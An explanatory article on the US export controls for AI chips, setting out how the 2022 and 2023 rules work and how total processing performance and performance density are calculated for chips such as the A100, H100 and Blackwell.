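# Total processing performance and performance density as measures for controlling AI chip exports

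## How the United States limits AI chip exports and why the measure changed in 2023

The United States government uses two measures, total processing performance and performance density, to decide which artificial-intelligence chips a company needs permission to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers export rules, introduced them in October 2023. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on, and performance density is TPP per square millimeter of chip. They replaced a year-old test that depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. By then Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, had two products for China that fell outside the old test but kept almost all of their computing speed for AI.

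### What an AI chip does

Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The basic step, a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers A and B and adds the product to a running total C, so that D = A × B + C. Engineers count this as two operations. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) suit AI because they carry out many of these steps at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the Tensor Cores that Nvidia added in 2017 to speed up these calculations. Each core multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 operations. Manufacturers add up the operations of all such units on a chip and quote the total in trillions of operations per second, or TOPS.

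A speed in TOPS means little without the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, trading precision for speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so a manufacturer can truthfully advertise several speeds for one chip. Multiplying speed by bit length removes most of the difference. For example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give 4,800. Recent Nvidia chips can also skip zeros when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. This technique, called sparsity, gives a still higher speed, but the export rules use the "dense" speed, which excludes that gain.

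A die is one piece cut from a silicon wafer, while a package is the finished unit that a customer buys and may hold several dies joined together. A larger die has room for more arithmetic units, but a single defect can ruin it. *All In*, a note on the 2023 controls by the research firm Rhodium Group, gives the example of a wafer with 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 of Apple's A13 phone processors, at 98 square millimeters each, the defects spoil about 3 percent of them. Only 66 of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip of 826 square millimeters, fit on the same wafer, and the defects spoil 30 percent of those. Chip designers therefore have a commercial reason, apart from export rules, to build one large processor from several smaller dies, as Nvidia did with its Blackwell generation in 2024.

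Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory, can limit a chip's performance, as can its arithmetic speed. Bandwidth has grown much more slowly than computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 or 3.4 years. Limited bandwidth slows a model most when it is writing text, because for each new piece of a word the chip reads a lot of data from memory and does little arithmetic on it.

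Performance also depends on the links between chips, because developers spread a large model over hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep passing results to one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, calculates how much the links can limit a model when it answers questions. If the chips exchange data at 50 gigabytes a second, communication alone caps the output of DeepSeek's model at 67 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. At 900 gigabytes a second, the cap rises to about 1,200. These limits are theoretical rather than measured, but they help explain why a regulator would consider restricting the links.

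### How an export rule works

BIS's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, list products in the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code and a technical description. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Exporters determine for themselves whether a product fits an entry's description. If it does and the entry covers the destination, they must apply for a license before shipping. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, and under a "presumption of approval" the applicant should expect approval. Between these two, BIS decides case by case. License exceptions are standing permissions for shipments that meet certain conditions.

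The United States sorts export destinations into lettered country groups, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains in its guide to the 2023 rule. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns for the United States, and D:4 contains those that raise missile technology concerns. Group D:5 contains arms-embargoed countries, including China, and BIS treats Macau the same way for AI chips. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain friendly countries. Some countries belong to more than one group. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, and the chip rule exempts it because it is in A:6.

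Factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would achieve little. BIS therefore relies on "foreign direct product" rules to claim authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The rules also cover chips that Chinese companies design and order from foreign factories.

### The test of October 2022

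The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China by letter. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that the government required a license for its A100 and the newer H100. According to SiliconANGLE (2022), a technology news site, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data transfer. Nvidia had expected up to $400 million in sales to China that quarter that the requirement might affect. Its smaller rival AMD had also learned of the restriction. *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that AMD could no longer sell its MI250 to China but believed that the MI100 was unaffected.

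A general rule followed on October 7. In it the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) cited China's use of advanced computing in military planning, electronic warfare, nuclear and missile design, and surveillance of its own citizens. A chip now needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- its bit length multiplied by its speed in TOPS, added up over all its processing units, came to 4,800 or more;
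- it could send and receive a combined 600 gigabytes a second or more to and from other chips, not counting memory.

License applications faced a presumption of denial, and the chip controls took effect on October 21, 2022. BIS meant them to be narrow. Kendler (2022), the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, told exporters in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* that the measures applied only to the most advanced chips and supercomputers then in existence. The controls were narrow largely because a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered. A chip of any computing speed could therefore go to China without a license under this entry, as long as its links stayed below 600 gigabytes a second.

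Nvidia avoided the controls almost at once by lowering the transfer rate. In November 2022, The Express Tribune carried a Reuters report on the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The second assurance mattered because the rule also covered chips that could be programmed to reach the restricted rate. Nvidia had started production in the third quarter. The August letter had already set out both conditions, so the company knew the general form of the test well before BIS published it.

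The H800 did the same for the H100. Its link speed was 400 gigabytes a second, down from 900, according to Zhao and colleagues, whose company bought H800s. Nvidia also slowed its 64-bit calculations, which matter in scientific simulation but very little in AI. The H800 kept the full speed of the H100 at 16 bits, and its score on the first condition was more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

### The two faults BIS set out to correct

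One problem was that exporters could not be sure how to calculate the score. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) received 43 public comments on the 2022 rules and replied to them in the revised rule. One commenter pointed out that TOPS depends on the word "operations", which the rule did not define and the industry uses inconsistently. Another asked for a formula. A third said that the rule's list of relevant operations, which included "bit-manipulation operations", could be read to cover any data processing, and asked what this meant for chips in network routers and switches. Makers of programmable chips had a further difficulty, because such a chip has no fixed processing capability until someone configures it.

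The complaints about the 2022 notes were fair. For basic computing units, the notes counted 2N − 1 operations for every output that depended on N inputs. Under a literal reading, a multiply-accumulate with three inputs, A, B and C, would count as five operations, while chip makers count two. The notes also took the bit length from the longest input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so a careful reader could calculate twice the score implied by the rule's worked example. That difference could decide whether a product reached the threshold of 4,800, and so whether it was legal to ship.

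BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered writing a practical handbook with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which gives it technical advice from industry, but decided it was better to simplify the rule itself and introduced TPP to do so. CSET regards TPP as extremely similar to the old score, with more detail to help companies comply. On that reading, this part of the revision clarified the threshold without changing it.

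The other fault was more serious. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had learned during the year that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the chips there, but CSET connects the finding with Nvidia's chips for China, and Rhodium Group lists the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 among the products that the new rule appeared to ban.

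Later experience supports BIS on this. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which its engineers rank with the best of 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues describe how they designed the model around the hardware. The chips compute on one batch of data while the results of another are in transit, so they spend less time waiting. Part of the traffic travels as 8-bit numbers, which are half the size of 16-bit ones. The model has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it needs about a tenth of the arithmetic that Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model does. Working around the slower links took considerable engineering skill, but they did not stop DeepSeek from training a leading model. Limiting link speed without limiting computing speed is therefore weak protection against a buyer with good engineers.

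Even without the link condition, a buyer could get the same total computing power from a larger number of smaller chips, each below the 4,800 threshold. Lowering the threshold for every chip would have prevented this, but, as CSET points out, it would also have caught gaming cards and discontinued data-center chips that the government did not want to control. BIS added performance density to distinguish modern data-center chips from old ones.

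### What the October 2023 rule changed

BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gave November 16 as the date on which it would take effect, but the official text has November 17, and that is the date that counts. The official text contains a slip of its own: one of the replies to commenters promises to keep the transfer-rate condition, which the new entry 3A090 does not contain. The main changes were these:

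- The transfer rate dropped out of the test. The line of 4,800 stayed, now in TPP, and a data-center chip that reaches it needs a license however slow its links are.
- Data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also need a license if their performance density is high enough.
- A second category, 3A090.b, took in data-center chips somewhat below the main line. Exporters can send these to China under a new license exception, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), if they notify BIS first and it raises no objection within 25 days.
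- Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, such as gaming cards, stayed free below a TPP of 4,800. From 4,800 upward they qualify for the same notification procedure.
- The controls spread from China and Macau to most of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which CSET counts as 43 additional countries. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries face a presumption of denial. For the others BIS generally presumes approval, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.
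- Chips in the upper category, 3A090.a, that are meant for data centers now need a license anywhere in the world if the buyer has such a headquarters or parent. A Chinese company can no longer get around the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Germany.

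## How to calculate a chip's total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total processing performance in the technical notes to entry 3A090. It is the result of this formula, added up over all the processing units on the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the right speed is harder because a chip's datasheet may list ten or more. The notes settle most of those choices. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote them in October 2023 and has kept them since. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats them almost word for word. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the policy on some sales to China, relies on the same definition.

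### The factor of two

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that a chip can carry out per second. Chip makers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so BIS doubles MacTOPS to match their datasheets. A speed given in TOPS, or in TFLOPS (the same unit for floating-point numbers), usually already includes this doubling, in which case the exporter only has to multiply it by the bit length to get total processing performance.

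BIS gives an example with two ways to reach a total processing performance of 4,800. A chip that does 600 trillion integer operations a second at 8 bits has 300 MacTOPS, and 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion floating-point operations a second at 16 bits has 150 MacTOPS, and 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800.

Chip makers usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, but some count it as one. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, points out in a blog post that a trillion multiply-accumulates a second can therefore be listed as either 1 TOPS or 2. If a maker advertises 300 TOPS at 8 bits, the chip's TPP is 2,400 under the usual convention but 4,800 if the maker counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation.

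An exporter who is unsure of a chip's speed can calculate it from the hardware. On Nvidia's developer forum, the user hiro tried this for the Jetson AGX Orin 32GB, a small computer for robots and other machines. Its graphics processor has 56 Tensor Cores running at 939 megahertz, and according to a reply, each core does 512 8-bit multiply-accumulates per clock cycle. The total is 56 × 512 × 939 million, or about 26.9 trillion multiply-accumulates a second. Counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations gives 54 TOPS, and multiplying the unrounded figure by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 431 for the Tensor Cores.

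### Peak speed, without sparsity

BIS bases TPP on a chip's highest theoretical speed, which is well above what users get in practice. Meta, for example, reported using about 38 to 43 percent of its H100s' peak 16-bit speed when it trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The theoretical peak does not depend on anyone's software, so two exporters should calculate the same TPP for the same chip.

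Under the notes, the peak is presumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in "a manual or brochure". That is the wording in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which the 2025 text still misprints as "in annual or brochure". For some exports, BIS no longer relies on the manufacturer's figure alone. Companies that want case-by-case review of sales to China under the January 2026 rule must have an independent laboratory based in the United States confirm the chip's specifications, including its TPP. BIS allows the laboratory to test a sample from each batch.

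The peak also has to be the dense speed. Sparsity does not add multiply-accumulate units to a chip. Dense TOPS reflects the number of these units available at a given precision, according to a blog post by the phone processor maker Qualcomm (2025).

Sparsity was part of hiro's difficulty. The Orin datasheet lists 54 TFLOPS at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, and the dense speed is 27. Multiplying 54 by 16 gives 864, twice the correct result. By coincidence, 54 is also the chip's dense speed at 8 bits. An exporter therefore has to know both the format and whether the figure is dense before multiplying.

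### Choosing the bit length and the mode

The calculation uses the bit length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, A and B. The length of C, the running total, does not count, which removes the ambiguity in the 2022 notes.

Companies running trained models often shorten the parameters to 4 bits to save memory but keep the data that passes through the model at 16 bits. If a chip multiplies a 4-bit input by a 16-bit one directly at 300 trillion operations a second, its TPP in that mode is 300 × 16 = 4,800, the same as if both inputs had 16 bits. Many chips instead lengthen the 4-bit number to 16 bits before multiplying, so the operation is an ordinary 16-bit one.

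When a chip supports several formats with different TPPs, the highest one counts. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 gaming card, for example, does 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second if it keeps the running totals in 32 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,640, and 330 trillion if it keeps them in 16 bits, which gives 5,280. Because the higher TPP counts, the card is over the limit of 4,800 for gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* also arrives at 5,280, from the 8-bit speed of 660 trillion.

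Exporters use the highest value when the same hardware has different modes, but BIS tells them to add together the TPPs of separate processing units. The Orin, for example, has two other AI accelerators besides its graphics processor. Nvidia advertises 200 sparse 8-bit TOPS for the whole product, of which the graphics processor supplies 108. If the sparse speed of the other two is also double their dense speed, the whole chip has a TPP of about 800.

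It is less clear whether this sum should include every type of core on a chip. Nvidia's chips contain general-purpose CUDA cores as well as Tensor Cores, and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe both as performing multiply-accumulates. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its Tensor Cores, for a TPP of 2,368. Its CUDA cores do another 44 trillion at 32 bits, which would add 1,408 and bring the total to 3,776. The H20 specifications that Tom's Hardware published give only the Tensor Core figure of 2,368.

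In its 2022 notes, BIS required the peak to be calculated with "all processing elements operating simultaneously", but it dropped those words in 2023. Whether to count all the elements together mattered for the H20, because one of the rule's thresholds is 2,400. Nvidia sold the chip in China without a license until April 2025, which suggests that BIS accepted a figure below 2,400.

### The H100 and the figure of 7,912

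Nvidia's datasheet for the main version of the H100 lists 1,979 TFLOPS at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits, with a footnote that both assume sparsity. The dense speeds are half of these, 989 and 1,979. The TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824 using the 16-bit speed, or 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 using the 8-bit speed. The two differ only because of rounding, and analysts generally quote 15,824. The plug-in card version is slower, at 756 dense TFLOPS at 16 bits, and its TPP is 12,096.

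The higher figure matches the chip's hardware specifications. The main version has 528 Tensor Cores, each of which does 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle at 16-bit precision. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, that comes to 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 989 trillion operations, since each multiply-accumulate counts as two.

Tom's Hardware gives the H100 a TPP of 7,912, exactly half the correct value. The article describes 989 as the speed "with sparsity", divides it by two and multiplies by 16. But 989 is already the dense speed, so the article removes the sparsity gain twice. Its figures for the RTX 4090 and the H20 correctly use dense speeds without halving them. The error does not change the H100's legal position, since 7,912 is still far above 4,800, but it makes the H20 appear to have 30 percent of the H100's TPP instead of 15 percent.

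Several other mistakes also double or halve the result:

| Calculation for the H100 | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 989 × 16 | None | 15,824 |
| 2 × 989 × 16 | Counting the 2 twice | 31,648 |
| 1,979 × 16 | Using the sparse speed | 31,664 |
| 989 × 32 | Using the length of the running total | 31,648 |
| 15,824 + 15,832 | Adding two modes of the same cores | 31,656 |
| 989 ÷ 2 × 16 | Halving a speed that is already dense | 7,912 |
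| 494.5 × 16 | Starting from MacTOPS and forgetting the 2 | 7,912 |

These errors are hard to spot because the wrong answer still looks reasonable, and two of them can cancel out. They can also put a chip on the wrong side of a legal threshold. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and the Bureau of Industry and Security names it as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Using its sparse speed would give a TPP of more than 31,000. For the RTX 4090, the error can make the TPP too low, because halving its dense speed gives a TPP of 2,640.

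### What 4-bit arithmetic does to TPP

Nvidia added 4-bit floating-point arithmetic to its data-center chips with the Blackwell generation in 2024. The table shows TPP in each mode, based on Nvidia's dense speeds. The Blackwell figures are for the chips in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Other Blackwell versions are somewhat slower.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 1,248 × 4 = 4,992 |
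| H100 (2022) | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | No such mode |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 |

The 4-bit mode doesn't change the TPP of the first Blackwell chip, but it raises Blackwell Ultra's by half, because Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic on that chip three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic instead of twice as fast. A chip's TPP is the highest value that any of its modes gives, so Blackwell Ultra's is 60,000, even though the chip is no faster than its predecessor at 8 or 16 bits. Anyone converting chips into H100-equivalents therefore needs to say which figure they use, because one Blackwell Ultra equals about 2.5 H100s by its 16-bit rating and 3.8 by its TPP.

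Blackwell Ultra is also an exception to the usual rule that a chip's dense speed is half its sparse speed. Nvidia lists its 4-bit speed as 20,000 trillion operations a second with sparsity and 15,000 without. Halving the sparse figure would give 10,000, and a TPP of 40,000 instead of 60,000, so it is safer to look up the dense speed than to infer it.

The new formats also make it slightly unclear which bit length to use. The notes refer to the inputs of the multiplication, which have 4 bits each in Nvidia's own 4-bit format, so a TPP of 60,000 seems the better reading. Counting all the bits the chip stores would give 67,500, because each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which raises the average to 4.5 bits per number.

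### Packages with several dies

Blackwell chips consist of two dies in one package. The TPP formula covers all processing units "on the integrated circuit", which could mean either the die or the package. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) covers packages of several dies only in relation to die area, the other input to performance density. BIS tells exporters to add up the areas of the logic dies in the package that use non-planar transistors, including stacked dies.

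The same approach almost certainly applies to TPP, because performance density would make little sense if an exporter divided the TPP of one die by the area of two. Entry 3A090 also refers to a list of examples of integrated circuits elsewhere in the control list, and that list includes multichip and three-dimensional circuits. The first Blackwell chip therefore has a TPP of 40,000, with 20,000 from each die. If exporters could rate each die separately, the chip would fall just under the January 2026 threshold of 21,000 instead of at nearly twice that level.

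A computer comes under the controls if any one of its chips reaches the limits. For this test, the exporter does not add together the performance of chips in separate packages, even if they share a board. Some older Nvidia boards, such as the K80, carried two processors joined by what Del Sozzo and colleagues call a relatively slow switch. An exporter would presumably rate each processor separately.

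License applicants must state the total TPP of each item by adding up the TPP of the chips in it, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters. For example, a server with eight H100s has a total TPP of 126,592. BIS can see from this total how much computing power the buyer will receive, but the total does not change the H100's category.

### Chips that do not fit the formula easily

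The entry covers programmable chips, even though their speed depends on how the customer configures them. Exporters can start from the peak speed in the maker's brochure, which is presumed to be the chip's maximum, but a customer might exceed it by building extra multipliers out of general-purpose logic.

The entry also covers in-memory processors, which multiply numbers inside the memory that stores them to avoid moving the data. The formula works as usual if the circuits are digital, but some designs represent numbers as voltages or currents and have no obvious bit length to use in it.

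In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated analog units separately, multiplying their TOPS by 8 whatever their precision. An analog array doing 600 trillion operations a second therefore scored 4,800. The 2023 formula has no separate line for analog units, and the entry now covers chips with "one or more digital processing units". If the same array takes 4-bit inputs, its score might be 2,400, and the entry might not cover a purely analog chip. Most analog designs contain some digital circuits, so the exporter still has to decide whether to include the analog part in the sum. The sensible course is to ask BIS for a classification.

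Some models have parameters that can only be −1, 0 or 1. A chip for such models never needs to multiply, because it can add a number, subtract it or ignore it. The result is mathematically the same as a multiply-accumulate, so BIS could reasonably count it as one, but it is unclear from the notes whether it would.

### What multiplying by bit length assumes

Until 2006, US export rules used a measure called composite theoretical performance, which also gave less weight to calculations with shorter numbers. A 16-bit operation counted half as much as a 64-bit one, whereas in TPP it counts a quarter as much. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure failed to separate ordinary computers from specialized high-performance ones. Its replacement, still used for general computers, counts only floating-point operations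 of 64 bits or more. It would leave out nearly all of an AI chip's useful speed. The H20, for example, does 1 trillion operations a second at 64 bits and 148 trillion at 16.

TPP rests on two assumptions. One is that halving the bit length doubles a chip's speed. This was true of the A100 down to single bits, for which Nvidia listed 4,992 trillion operations a second, but the ratio depends on the chip's design. Numbers of half the length need half the memory and wiring, while the circuits that multiply them shrink to about a quarter of the size. A designer can therefore more than double the speed by giving more of the chip to short formats, as Nvidia did with Blackwell Ultra.

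The other assumption is that an operation's value is proportional to its bit length. Eight 2-bit multiply-accumulates then count the same as one at 16 bits, though Cadence objects that they are "not the same thing at all". They cannot replace a 16-bit calculation when a model needs the precision. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) finds that most AI accelerators run models best at 8 or 16 bits, considering both speed and accuracy. For models run at 8 or 16 bits, a TPP based on the 4-bit mode, like Blackwell Ultra's 60,000, overstates what the chip can do.

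Weighting speed by bit length, as TPP does, is still better than not weighting it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a well-known estimate of Nvidia's progress mixes speeds measured at precisions from 16 bits down to 4, and is nearly double their own estimate. TPP removes most of the inflation that comes from mixing precisions.

TPP instead understates a chip's usefulness when a model works well at 4 bits. Each 4-bit operation is then as useful to the owner as a 16-bit one but adds only a quarter as much to TPP. The first Blackwell chip and an imaginary chip with the same 16-bit speed but no shorter formats both have a TPP of 40,000, but Blackwell can calculate four times as fast on such a model. A company designing a chip to stay under a TPP limit therefore has a reason to support the shortest format its customers can use. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 can do almost 300 trillion operations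 a second at 16 bits, or almost 1,200 trillion at 4 bits.

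## How to calculate performance density and why it catches smaller chips

A limit on each chip's TPP does not limit how many chips a buyer can order. The Bureau of Industry and Security added performance density in October 2023 to prevent "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together be as powerful as a restricted one. Performance density catches these smaller chips because cutting a chip into equal pieces reduces its TPP and area in the same proportion, so each piece has the same performance density as the whole chip.

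### The formula and the area that counts

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and one logic die of about 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. A data-center chip falls in the upper category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92, just under the A100's. The notification tier, 3A090.b, uses lower density cutoffs of 3.2 and 1.6. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the same cutoffs for the January 2025 version of the entry.

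The applicable die area is the total area of the chip's logic dies that are made on a process that uses non-planar transistors. Logic dies process data, unlike memory dies, which store it. The whole area of a qualifying die counts, including on-chip memory, link circuits and empty space.

A transistor is a switch. dipsingh's blog post *Transistor Advances* explains that a part called the gate controls the current between two others, the source and the drain. In a planar transistor, the current runs through a flat channel with the gate on top. When manufacturers made the gates very short, current leaked through even with the switch off. They solved this by raising the channel into a thin vertical fin, so that the gate touches it on three sides. The newest designs wrap the gate all the way around the channel. Both the fin and the wrap-around designs are non-planar.

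TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's AI chips, switched to transistors with fins in its 16-nanometer process in the mid-2010s. According to the online chip reference WikiChip, that process fits up to twice as many logic gates in a given area as TSMC's planar 28-nanometer process. The type of transistor is therefore a rough sign of how modern a process is. It is also less open to dispute than the nanometer figure, which once gave the length of a transistor's gate but is now largely a marketing name.

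BIS does not explain in the rule why it leaves out memory and planar dies, but counting them would make it easy to lower a chip's density without reducing its performance. The H100 comes with five stacks of eight memory dies. If each memory die measures about 100 square millimeters, the 40 dies would add 4,000 square millimeters to the H100's 814 and reduce its density from 19.4 to about 3.3. The H100 would still need a license because of its TPP, but a smaller chip with the same mix of logic and memory could drop out of the upper category. Many packages also contain an interposer, a slab of silicon wiring larger than the processor on top of it, which would add more area if it counted. And if planar logic counted, a manufacturer could add a cheap die from an old factory to increase the area.

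Performance density can depend heavily on which dies count toward the area, as AMD's MI300X shows. The chip has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimeters each, stacked on four dies of about 370 square millimeters each that handle memory and communication. All twelve use non-planar transistors, so they all count, and the applicable area is about 2,400 square millimeters. With a TPP of 20,918, the performance density is 8.7. If AMD had made the lower dies on a planar process, only the computing dies would count and the performance density would be 22.7.

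Memory stacks have recently become harder to classify. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory sits on a base die that contains logic. For HBM4, the newest generation, SK Hynix and Samsung use base dies made with non-planar logic processes. On a literal reading of the rule, these base dies now count toward the applicable area, although the memory dies above them do not.

### Cutting an A100 into pieces

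Suppose a manufacturer divides the A100 into equal parts and sells each part in its own package for use in data centers:

| Pieces | TPP of each | Area of each (mm²) | Performance density | In the upper category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | Yes, on TPP alone |
| 2 | 2,496 | 413 | 6.04 | Yes, on density |
| 3 | 1,664 | 275 | 6.04 | Yes, on density |
| 4 | 1,248 | 207 | 6.04 | No, TPP is below 1,600 |

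Without the density test, an exporter could avoid the license requirement by cutting an A100 in half. Under the test, even a third of an A100 needs a license, but a quarter does not, because the test does not apply below a TPP of 1,600. Four quarters avoid the requirement only if they are packaged separately, because in one package they would count as a single chip with a TPP of 4,992.

Newer chips have to be cut into more pieces:

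| Chip | TPP | Pieces needed to get below 4,800 | Pieces needed to get below 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2 | 4 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 4 | 10 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 9 | 26 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 13 | 38 |

The density test roughly triples the number of pieces, since 1,600 is a third of 4,800. It makes splitting more expensive without preventing it.

The example also assumes that a small chip can be as dense as a large one, which is broadly realistic. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) describes Ogopogo, a processor design made of dies of only 112 square millimeters. Its estimated computing speed per square millimeter is 24 percent below that of Nvidia's much larger B200, but Ogopogo uses an older 7-nanometer process. Adjusted for the process, its speed per square millimeter is 19 percent above the B200's. These figures are for 64-bit calculations, so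 they are not performance densities in the legal sense, but they show that small dies can use their area efficiently.

Still, each piece of a real chip would need its own memory and link circuits, which add area but not TPP. If a third of an A100 grows by about 2 percent, from 275 to just over 281 square millimeters, its density drops below 5.92. It would therefore probably end up in the notification tier instead of the upper category. Pieces of an H100 have much more margin because their density starts at 19.4.

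Splitting a chip into smaller ones also makes each one less conspicuous to the factory that makes it. CSET's *A Growing Yard* describes guidance for chip factories to investigate designs with both high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The A100 has 54 billion transistors. A chip a third of its size would have about 18 billion, so it would not have prompted an investigation, even if it needed a license.

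### What the extra chips cost

The main technical drawback of splitting a large chip into smaller ones is that the chips must communicate more. Suppose several chips share the multiplication of two large n-by-n matrices, and each computes an m-by-m block of the result. Each chip must fetch m rows of one matrix and m columns of the other, or 2mn numbers, and perform m²n multiply-accumulates, which is m/2 for each number fetched. If four smaller chips divide one chip's block equally, m is half as large for each of them, so they do half as many multiply-accumulates per number fetched and the total traffic doubles. With ten chips, the traffic rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

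Links between packages are slower and use more energy per bit than the short wires within a single die. Entry 3A090 no longer restricts their transfer rate, however, so expense is the only obstacle to a manufacturer giving a chip with a TPP of 1,500 the fastest links it can build.

The other costs come from duplicated hardware. A buyer who replaces 1,000 A100s with quarter-size chips needs 4,000 packages, more board space, more network connections and probably more switches. The arithmetic uses about as much power as before, but the links and switches use more. Manufacturing savings offset some of these costs, because smaller dies lose less silicon to defects.

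There is little public evidence on the total cost of using smaller chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that a training cluster of B30As, a version of Nvidia's B300 proposed for China with about half the computing power, would cost about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth. That estimate covers halving one very large chip. If every further halving also added 20 percent, which is only a guess, a four-way split would cost 44 percent more than the original, a ten-way split about 83 percent more, and a 26-way split about 2.4 times as much.

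The penalty may be smaller for running finished models than for training them. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) proposes running language models on a supercomputer with thousands of identical small accelerators to minimize the cost per token generated. The results come from simulation, but they suggest that an engineer might choose many small chips even without an export rule.

The floor of 1,600 therefore weakens the protection against a determined buyer by a fair amount. A chip with a quarter of an A100's performance would be practical, and a state that wanted the computing power badly enough could pay the extra cost of using more of them. The rule protects much better against copies of the newest chips, because dividing a Blackwell into 26 parts would mean designing a very different machine.

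### Why newer chips are denser

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) describes a chip's computing power as roughly the number of transistors per unit of area, which depends on the manufacturing process, multiplied by the area. Dividing by area leaves the part that depends on the process. Performance density therefore rises from one generation to the next, although design matters too:

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Million transistors per mm² | Performance density |
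|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 26 | 2.5 |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 66 | 6.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 814 | 98 | 19.4 |
| L4 (2023) | 1,936 | 294 | 122 | 6.6 |

From the V100 to the A100, transistor density and performance density both rose about 2.5 times, so a better manufacturing process can account for the whole gain. From the A100 to the H100, transistor density rose 1.5 times but performance density rose 3.2 times. Most of that gain came from design, including a faster clock and Tensor Cores that did twice as many multiply-accumulates per clock cycle.

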